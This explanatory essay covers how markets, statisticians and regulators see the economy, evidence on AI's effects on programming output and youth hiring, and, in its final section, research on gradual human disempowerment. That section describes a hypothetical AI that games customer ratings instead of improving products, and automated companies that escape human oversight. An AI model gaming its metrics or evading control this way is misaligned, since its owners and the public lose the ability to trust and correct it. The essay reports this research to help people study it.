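
When the announcement's typical error is 4 points, sellers should give it a weight of only about 6%, but they give it 20%. Reducing the error slightly, to 3 points, makes prices worse because sellers then rely on the announcement even more.

The harm is greater for the average price than for individual prices. Without an announcement, the sellers' private errors cancel out, so with many sellers the average price change is almost exactly right. The 4-point announcement is a common shock that adds the same error to every seller's price change, so the average is typically wrong by 0.8 points. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) confirms in a broader class of models that when people want to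 match each other, they respond more to public information and the economy as a whole becomes more volatile.

Many readers took Morris and Shin's result as an argument against openness by central banks. Svensson (2005), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that it actually supports openness except in very special circumstances. The formulas bear this out. A small improvement in the announcement does harm only if

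$$\alpha < (2r-1)(1-r)\,\beta$$

The inequality can hold only if matching others matters more than being right. Its right-hand side is never more than $\beta/8$, so the announcement's typical error must also be at least 2.8 times that of a private estimate. Having an announcement is worse than having none only if $\alpha < (2r-1)\beta$, which is impossible if the announcement is at least as accurate as a private estimate.

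Official statistics usually meet that standard easily, even though statisticians later revise them, because an office that collects hundreds of prices can measure a general change far more accurately than a seller that sees only its own. Morris, Shin and Tong called Svensson's comment an important contribution and wrote that it had opened a debate about how large the effect is.

James and Lawler (2007) continued that debate in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*. They let the central bank in the model act on what it knows, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's original conclusion. One reason may be that if a central bank has already used its information to steady the economy, publishing it is less useful, while any errors in it still mislead everyone at once.

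Svensson's reply is also less reassuring about public information that does not come from statistical offices. A rumour about next year's garlic-press prices may be much less accurate than what each seller knows from its own orders, but it can still move the price if every seller has heard it and knows that the others have too.

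## Who has a better view, and could AI give anyone the whole view?

Statistical offices, platforms and regulators usually see a much larger part of the economy than a seller does. Most do so by recording one kind of event for many participants. Amazon records every garlic press sold on its site, but none sold in kitchen shops.

| Observer | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping platform | Searches, offers and sales on its own site | Sales elsewhere, and sellers' plans |
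| Stock exchange | Every order and trade on its own market | Orders on other exchanges, and why people trade |
| Clearing house, which settles trades | What each member firm bought and sold that day | Cancelled orders, and what happened within the day |
| Payroll processor | Pay at the firms that use it | Other firms, and why its clients hire or stop hiring |
| AI company | What people ask its models to do | Use of rival models, and what people do with the answers |
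| Statistical office | A sample of the whole economy, and later tax records | Changes too recent or too local for its surveys |
| Financial regulator | Whatever it has the power to demand | Firms outside its powers, and facts nobody records |

Clearing-house reports often show only the difference between what a firm bought and what it sold. Most of the high-frequency trading in the Flash Crash would not appear in such a report.

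ADP, an American payroll processor, handles the pay of more than 26 million workers, or about one in six employees. It can follow individual occupations from month to month, and researchers have used its records to study young workers. But its clients chose to use ADP, so they are not a random sample of employers.

AI companies have a newer kind of view, of the work people use their models for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its Economic Index since February 2025. A program sorts conversations with Claude by the type of work involved, so researchers do not have to read them. In the first report, which used about a million conversations, 37% concerned computing and mathematical work, although only about 3% of American workers have such jobs. Part of this gap may be due to programmers preferring Claude to other models. Anthropic can see that a manager asked for help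 with a redundancy letter, but not whether the manager sent it.

### How good are the official figures?

Every month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks employers how many people they have on their payrolls. American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* puts the sample at about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. Once a year, the BLS checks the results against tax records that nearly all employers have to file. Economic Policy Institute's *Today’s BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* explains that these records are more accurate than the survey but arrive later.

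The check for March 2025 found a large error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025), released that September, estimated that the survey had counted 911,000 jobs too many. The final figure, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published in February, was 861,000, or 0.5% of all jobs. (Sheehan, in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*, gives 898,000, which is the seasonally adjusted figure.)

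An error of 0.5% hardly changes the estimate of how many Americans have jobs, but it matters a lot for the trend. The error built up over 12 months, so the survey overstated job growth by about 72,000 a month on average. If employment was really growing by 70,000 a month, the survey would have shown about twice that. A firm that expanded in spring 2025 because hiring looked strong had to wait until the following February for the final correction.

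That error was unusually large. Over ten years, the average revision, up or down, has been 0.2% of employment. For March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates that the survey overcounted jobs by only 79,000. The final figure is due in February 2027.

The 2026 error is so small partly because larger errors offset each other. The survey counted 178,000 private jobs too many, so it must have counted 99,000 government jobs too few. Many individual industries have larger percentage errors than the total, mainly because the sample includes fewer employers from each one. A firm studying its own industry therefore gets a less reliable figure than an economist studying the whole country.

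Fewer people now answer official surveys. In the household survey that produces the American unemployment rate, roughly 90% of selected households took part in the early 2010s, but fewer than 70% did in 2025. In Britain, the response rate for the equivalent survey fell to about 17% in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics stopped publishing the results for several months.

Asking more households does not solve this problem if those who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 4% of the people who reply are unemployed, compared with 6% of those who don't. The survey then understates unemployment by 0.2 percentage points if 10% don't reply, and by 0.6 points if 30% don't. Statisticians reduce the error by giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom reply, such as young people, but this cannot correct for unknown differences between those who reply and those who don't within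 each group.

Sometimes there is no figure. The American government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the BLS stopped collecting data. Employers could later look up how many people they had employed in October, so the payroll figure exists. But the BLS did not question households about October afterwards, so the month has no official unemployment rate, the first gap in a monthly series that goes back to 1948. The BLS also could not collect most of October's consumer prices later. Many shops still have records of what they charged, but nobody has put them together.

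### A record of every order

A regulator can avoid sampling errors by demanding every record. American regulators do this through the Consolidated Audit Trail, which covers orders to buy and sell shares and options.

Before the Consolidated Audit Trail existed, the SEC had to combine records from many places. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) recounts that brokers answered the agency's questions for decades on paper forms called blue sheets, and from the late 1980s in a standard electronic format. Several groups of exchanges kept more detailed records, but merging them was slow and often caused errors. The slow investigation of the Flash Crash showed how serious these problems were.

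The SEC proposed the audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. The proposal was long, so work on it had presumably begun earlier, but the crash made the need for an audit trail obvious. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was fully in place.

Every firm reports what it did with each order it handled. The system links these reports to trace each order from the first broker to the trade or cancellation. Investigators can therefore look for spoofing, which depends on cancelled orders. The electronic blue sheets contain only completed trades, so they don't show those orders.

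The audit trail would still not show how the Flash Crash began, because it does not cover futures. It would omit both the mutual fund company's E-mini sales and Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders, so investigators would have to match it with the futures exchange's records.

Tracking the market has also been expensive. The 2016 plan projected 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had estimated that it would cost about $56 million a year to run. The original 2025 budget was over $248 million, and savings have since brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

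The system also raises privacy concerns. The head of an industry group called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In January 2026, the SEC ended the requirement to collect customers' names and other personal details. Regulators can still follow an anonymous customer across exchanges, but they have to ask brokers who the customer is.

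On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed running the audit trail itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still report largely the same data. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), 29 exchanges and associations now share responsibility for the system, and the public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027.

### What can regulators not measure about AI?

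The audit trail records what traders do, but not whether they are acting on an AI model's output. In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked its members how they monitor the use of AI. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), draws on 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collect some data on AI, usually through surveys. Fewer than half collect it every year, and none more often, although a firm can switch to a new model within days.

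The Financial Stability Board says there are not yet any direct indicators of whether AI makes firms trade alike, such as measures of how AI models interact or stress test results. It noted in 2017 that this would be hard to monitor.

Inconsistent definitions make even simple counts of AI use unreliable. Suppose ten banks adapt the same outside model, and five report it as an outside model while the other five report it as one they developed themselves. The regulator may then believe that only five banks depend on the supplier. Financial regulators often have no authority over these suppliers, so they may be unable to check the count with them.

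For now, the Board suggests indirect measures. For example, it cites a 2024 study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in the volume of share trading, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage is almost a natural experiment, because it takes the tool away from everyone at a time traders didn't choose. But this method doesn't show whether ChatGPT's users had been making the same trades, and it will work less well as more traders keep a second model ready.

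In November 2026, the Board published 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*).

### What Uber drivers learned from their own records

Participants can sometimes get a better view by pooling their records. Uber used to pay its British drivers by distance and time, and kept a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023, and later in the rest of the country. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately with place, time and other factors, some of them undisclosed. Drivers can no longer see the fare, and Uber bars them from asking passengers what they paid.

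Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got around this by using data protection law, which gives people in Britain the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They combined the records of 258 drivers, who had requested their data through a non-profit called Worker Info Exchange. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips and included passengers' fares. This gave the drivers more than their distributed knowledge, because they could not have worked out the fares by pooling only what they had seen themselves.

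The table shows average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation. Drivers still have to pay for fuel, insurance and the car out of these amounts.

| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Only time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The fall is larger in the first row because drivers spent more time waiting. Among the 114 drivers with records for every month of both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. None of them could have told from their own pay whether their experience was typical.

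Uber had said its share of fares remained stable, and on average this was right, since drivers still received a mean of 75% per trip. But Binns and colleagues found that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips. Suppose a driver gets £9 of a £10 fare and £24 of a £40 fare. The driver's share is 90% of the first fare and 60% of the second, or 75% on average, but 66% of the £50 that the passengers paid. The researchers calculate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, was 38% higher after dynamic pricing began than in 2020 and 2021. In December 2024, Uber began to show drivers a weekly average of its share, but it still does not show them its share of each fare.

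Drivers also complained that they could no longer predict their pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it. A model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. One trained on 2022 did far worse in 2023 than guessing the average would have. But one trained on 2023 explained 89% of the variation in 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

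Changes in Uber's records may explain some of this sudden failure. In February 2022, Uber changed how it recorded fares. A model trained on trips from 2017 still explained 79% of the variation in 2023, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless.

The 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 in Britain, were volunteers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to request their data. The study also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in traffic, passenger demand or the number of drivers. Uber has much better data on most of these, so it could probably estimate the effect more accurately than the drivers can.

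### Could a computer calculate a whole economy?

AI can help with many of these gaps, for example by matching records that have no common identifier or reading millions of invoices that no statistician has time for. The debate about economic planning is a century old, and its latest version is about whether AI could also give somebody a view of the whole economy.

Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not know whether it was wasting steel or land, because neither would have a market price. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find suitable prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short. In an essay published in 1967, he added that a computer could now solve the necessary equations in less than a second.

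Lange's successors have a good case that computers are powerful enough for the calculations planners need. Suppose an economy makes a million products, and each requires 100 others. To calculate how much of each product the economy must make to supply households with a given list of goods, planners would need about 100 million multiplications per round, and perhaps 50 rounds. An ordinary laptop can do this in under a minute. In 1993, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell based a detailed proposal for a planned economy on calculations of this kind.

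Choosing the best list is much harder. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in a 2012 essay that, with standard methods, the time this takes can grow with roughly the 3.5th power of the size of the problem. A thousand times as many products could then take about 30 billion times as long. But this is a worst case, and planners might be satisfied with a plan that is good rather than the best.

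Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued in 2019 that Walmart and Amazon are as large as some national economies, yet coordinate their own operations largely without internal markets. Critics usually reply that these companies rely on prices from outside markets to work out what their plans cost. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig suggested in 2025 that AI could lead to more centralized decisions, because it can turn people's local knowledge into data that a head office can use.

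This addresses Hayek's main objection, which was always about the data rather than the equations. But in a 1968 lecture he also argued that competition is a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. A cook may have no idea what she would pay for a kind of garlic press that nobody has made yet. Until a manufacturer makes the press and tries to sell it, nobody has that knowledge for an AI to collect.

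An AI could run such trials itself, but it would have to wait for enough customers. Suppose 10% of the people who look at a press buy it at £12, and a seller wants to know whether 11% would buy it at £11. To detect that difference reliably, the seller needs to show each price to about 15,000 people. If 200 people look at the press each week, the test takes almost three years, no matter how intelligent the AI is. The AI could save time by studying similar presses, but it would have to assume that customers see them in the same way.

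### Can a model be as complex as what it models?

Hayek made a more general argument in *The Sensory Order*, his 1952 book on psychology. He held that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects. It follows that no mind can fully explain itself or an equally complex mind.

Hayek illustrated this with an adding machine. A machine that displays whole numbers from 0 to 99 can add 2,550 different pairs of numbers without exceeding 99, but it cannot display the number 2,550. Similarly, a computer that is part of an economy cannot hold a complete model of that economy, because the model would have to include the computer itself as well as everything else.

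This rules out a complete model, but most people don't need one. The adding machine could still give its answer to the nearest thousand by displaying a 3. Coarse models of the economy can work well too, as the simulation by Mi and colleagues did for the distribution of household spending.

Whether a coarse model is good enough depends on the question. A central bank setting interest rates can manage without knowing how many garlic presses each shop has in stock, but someone planning the production of garlic presses can't. A coarse figure can also be accurate but hide the change that matters, as the average of 75% did for Uber's drivers.

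### What happens when everyone's model improves?

A seller with the only good model in a market could learn its rivals' habits and take advantage of them. But rivals can buy good models too, and their decisions will then depend on what those models predict. The first seller now has to predict the other models' predictions, including their predictions about itself.

In some cases, participants trying to predict each other cannot all succeed, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a large shop and a small one each hold a sale every week, on either Monday or Tuesday. The large shop wants the same day as the small one, to take its customers, and the small shop wants a different day. If both always predicted correctly, the large shop would always choose the small shop's day, and the small shop would always avoid the large shop's day. Both cannot happen, so at least one shop must sometimes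 predict wrongly.

The best either shop can do is choose at random. Each can then know that the other will choose Monday about half the time, but not what it will do next week. If both shops wanted to hold their sales on the same day, this problem would not arise, and better models could help them both.

If many participants use the same AI model, the company that supplies it may find them easier to predict. The company could ask its model a typical customer's question and see what the model recommends. But it would still need to know the customer's costs, stock and instructions, and it would learn little about people who use other models.

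Better programs also create more activity to observe. According to the SEC, the number of price quotes for American options on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. To keep up, an observer would have had to process about 28 times as many quotes per day by the end of that period.

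## What can workers, firms and statisticians see of AI's effect on jobs and output?

Programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records, so researchers can compare what programmers believe about AI with what happens to the output of individual programmers, their employers and the whole industry.

### What programmers noticed about their own speed

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each programmer listed real tasks from a large software project they knew well, with an average of five years' experience on it, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The programmers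 completed 246 tasks in total. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

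A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the programmers believed it had taken about 48.

The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But a programmer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Keeping records would hardly have helped, because each programmer did only about 15 tasks. If the standard deviation of times for similar tasks is half their average, the difference between eight tasks with AI and seven without has a standard error of about 26%, which is larger than the slowdown.

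When using AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. In a second trial, begun in August 2025, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate extends to a 9% slowdown. METR (2026) considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the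 pay from $150 an hour to $50.

If AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's work and 60% on the other half, it saves 35% overall. But if the programmer keeps tasks from the second half out of the trial, the researchers will measure only 10%. So as AI becomes more useful, this sort of trial measures its usefulness less accurately. Programmers' own reports can't correct this error, since the first trial showed how wrong they can be.

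### What a company can count

A company can add up the work of all its programmers, which removes much of the noise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for programmers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review.

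The records cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests. Active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each programmer's output changed after they started using it, and compared that with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose one programmer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 36, while coworkers without AI go from 20 to 24. The estimated effect of AI is then a factor of 36/24, or 1.5. But if the coworkers reached 24 because an AI tool was reviewing their code faster, AI's full effect was 36/20, or 1.8.

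The main estimate for the company is a factor of about 1.5. Only about 12% came when a programmer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The estimate comes from comparing colleagues, which removes any change that reached all of them at once, including changes caused by AI. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the remaining increase also came from AI, so AI's effect lies somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09.

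The gain was about 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, which used old and complicated projects.

Doubling the number of pull requests did not necessarily double the value of the work, and a manager who watched only that target would not have seen how the work changed. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is some evidence that programmers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces. However, the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewed most of the code instead. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but this measure does not count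 faults that nobody has found yet.

### How can a large gain disappear before it reaches customers?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using three generations of tools together: programs that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

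| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Limited review time can cause such a gap. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and can review 12. If AI lets it write 20, it can still release only 12, so its output rises by 20% instead of 100%.

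Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible version of this idea, in which people can partly make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how much the next stage depends on what it receives rather than on human effort, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one can replace the other. $\sigma$ is estimated at 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3. If $\theta$ is 0.5, a 10% gain at one stage becomes a 4.5% gain at the next, and a 180% gain becomes 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. Programmers who write less code themselves can spend more time reviewing, a remedy the formula leaves out.

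The gain shrinks again when the software reaches the public. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on the Apple and Google app stores and among Chrome browser extensions, but has changed little on SourceForge, a software download site. Judging by ratings or downloads, total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data don't show which, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

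A large amount of AI-written code is weak evidence of a large gain in output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this increased code contributions by only 3.6%.

### How do you count jobs that never existed?

People who lose their jobs know it, and official statistics count them. But when a manager decides not to replace someone who has left, nobody is dismissed. The manager knows about that one unfilled post, but the person who would have been hired doesn't know there would have been a job. A job seeker who sends 100 applications without success can't tell whether AI has reduced the number of jobs or increased the number of applicants.

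In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would imply. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that AI's effect may be showing up as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. White-collar employment has fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the missing jobs are ones that employers never created.

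To count such jobs, an economist has to decide how many there would otherwise have been. The simplest way to build this counterfactual trend is to extend past growth in a straight line. According to Axios, finance, information, and professional and business services added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023. If they had continued at that rate for 42 months, until October 2026, they would have added about 2.1 million. Adding the 700,000 jobs that disappeared gives a gap of 2.8 million.

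The table shows how other assumptions would change this. The figure of 500,000 for over-hiring is hypothetical.

| Assumed employment without the slowdown | Missing jobs |
|---|---|
| Growth of 49,000 a month from April 2023 | 2.8 million |
| The same growth, but employers had 500,000 surplus staff in April 2023 | 2.3 million |
| Half the growth, no surplus staff | 1.7 million |
| Half the growth, 500,000 surplus staff | 1.2 million |
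| No growth, no surplus staff | 0.7 million |

In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, puts the gap at about 3 million jobs, double the 1.5 million figure. That is 8% of the jobs these sectors would have had on their pre-pandemic trend. He calls his figure an approximation and argues that even a generous reduction would leave 2 million.

There are good reasons to expect slower job growth than in the 2010s. Two Federal Reserve economists estimate that the American economy needs to add fewer than 10,000 jobs a month in 2026 to keep unemployment steady, according to a summary by the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources. That is the lowest figure in at least 65 years, and they attribute it to low immigration and many retirements. Whatever AI does, employers can't keep adding workers at the old rate if the workforce has almost stopped growing.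 White-collar employers could still attract people from other sectors, so it isn't clear how much white-collar job growth should slow.

Choosing the right trend would still not show what caused the gap. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists the correction of pandemic over-hiring, simpler ways of working, and automation, including AI, as possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in these sectors has kept growing while employment has shrunk. AI could have this effect, but so could cutting staff who had too little to do. RBC, a Canadian bank, thinks it is too early to attribute a lasting change to AI. It points out that American productivity was recently growing at 0.8% a year, compared with more than 3% when computers and the internet spread.

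### Is AI keeping young people out of work?

Comparing occupations avoids some of the problems with extending a trend, because a recession or a fall in immigration affects many occupations at once. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes this comparison with pay records from ADP, the American payroll processor. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees of the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

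Employment data showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with 6% overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap came mainly from less hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs more often than before.

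This large change is hard to see in total employment because workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Growth in less exposed occupations also offset most of the fall among these workers, so their employment across all occupations fell by only 1.9%.

Some young people may have chosen occupations less exposed to AI. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations would each have employed 100 young people, but ten choose the second kind instead of the first. The exposed occupations then employ 90 and the others 110, a gap of 18%, although everyone has a job. But such switching can't explain why total employment of the youngest workers fell while every older age group in the sample grew.

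Several other differences between the occupations might explain the gap. Responding to an earlier version of the paper, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the pattern was probably not an early effect of AI. One possible explanation is interest rates, which started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the factor being tested. The table compares employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed of the five groups.

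| Occupations made comparable in | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates seem to explain almost nothing. But the measure of sensitivity to them comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected offices. Remote work explains a little here, but much more in a study by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, which used online career profiles and job advertisements.

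Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the last estimate in the table is too uncertain to rule out zero. It isn't clear that economists should make this adjustment. If AI does best at the kind of work people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, skipping the adjustment attributes too much of the gap to AI. Economists can't tell from the payroll records which explanation is right.

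Pandemic over-hiring explains part of a longer decline. The occupations most exposed to AI gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss undid the pandemic gain and returned these occupations to their old relative level by November 2022. They then lost another 17 points, which a correction alone should not have caused. Measuring from the 2020 peak would overstate the loss by more than two thirds, so comparisons between occupations also depend on the starting point.

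The overall gap is much smaller in official data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample and 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose estimate is also consistent with zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. One possible reason is that young people who could not get jobs at ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms, found them elsewhere. Changes in how the government weights its survey may also distort the comparison.

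Evidence from other countries is mixed too. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall for a while without a noticeable drop in headcount. If an employer has 100 young workers and normally replaces the 20 who leave each year, a 10% cut in hiring reduces their number by only 2% in the first year.

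Statistics Canada, also in 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was hurting them. AI may still have reduced hiring further in exposed jobs, but a fall in youth hiring alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

### Why is AI's share of the change so hard to isolate?

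The American payroll data show fairly clearly that employers in the sample are hiring fewer young people for occupations exposed to AI. The best evidence that AI is partly responsible comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first kind but not consistently in the second. The fall was steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, though the researchers describe it as a correlation.

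To measure AI's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, but they are running out of people and firms that don't use AI to compare against. METR's programmers did not want to work without AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, only 36 programmers still worked without AI after the last model release in the study. Occupations less exposed to AI are also an imperfect comparison, because they may be taking in people who could not find work in more exposed ones.

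Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't might help, but ADP's records are anonymous, so researchers can't match them with data on which firms use AI. Even if they could, the comparison could mislead, because a growing firm may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire, while a struggling firm may buy AI because it has already decided to cut staff.

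## Could an automated economy drift from what people want without participants noticing?

Several AI researchers argue that people's influence over what the economy produces could shrink gradually even as sales, profits and living standards rise. Official figures might not show the decline, because statisticians count jobs and output but nobody measures this influence. The researchers are describing a possible future, and they rely more on arguments and stories than on data.

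### How could each step look like progress?

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap in how well people can pursue these two kinds of goals, because a program can try a huge number of ways to raise a figure but can't do the same for a goal that nobody can measure.

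Suppose the owner of a garlic press company lets an AI system run the business and judges the system by profit and customer ratings. At first the system finds cheaper steel and answers complaints sooner, so the owner and customers both gain. Later it discovers that asking for a rating on the day the press arrives, before anything can break, raises ratings more than improving the press does. The owner sees ratings rise in both periods.

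The owner could fix this by counting only ratings given after a year. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. He thinks the systems will eventually be so complex that people will need AI to find the fixes, and that they will judge that AI by another easy measure.

Competition could push companies to automate their management even if their owners had doubts. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, because deals between them settle faster, and they sell people goods at very low prices. Regulators can't follow the transactions and struggle to prove in court that the cheap goods harm consumers. Even company boards can't tell whether the firms are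 "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people realise that the companies' aims threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

Critch retells this story with different details. Companies automate managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same because companies face the same pressure to produce faster. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there no matter who leads, even if someone briefly wanders off. No single company's decision looks like the cause, since another company would have taken the same step.

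*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might lose influence along with their jobs. People steer the economy deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer it without trying, because institutions need them. Employers have to pay workers, who spend the money on things they want, and governments can't entirely ignore the people who pay taxes and serve in the army. In the United States, pay has been about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

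If AI does the work instead, this second kind of influence weakens without anybody voting to give it up. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. They also argue that the problem spreads, because companies can use their profits to influence politics, and a government that shares out the wealth AI creates gains power over everyone who relies on the payments.

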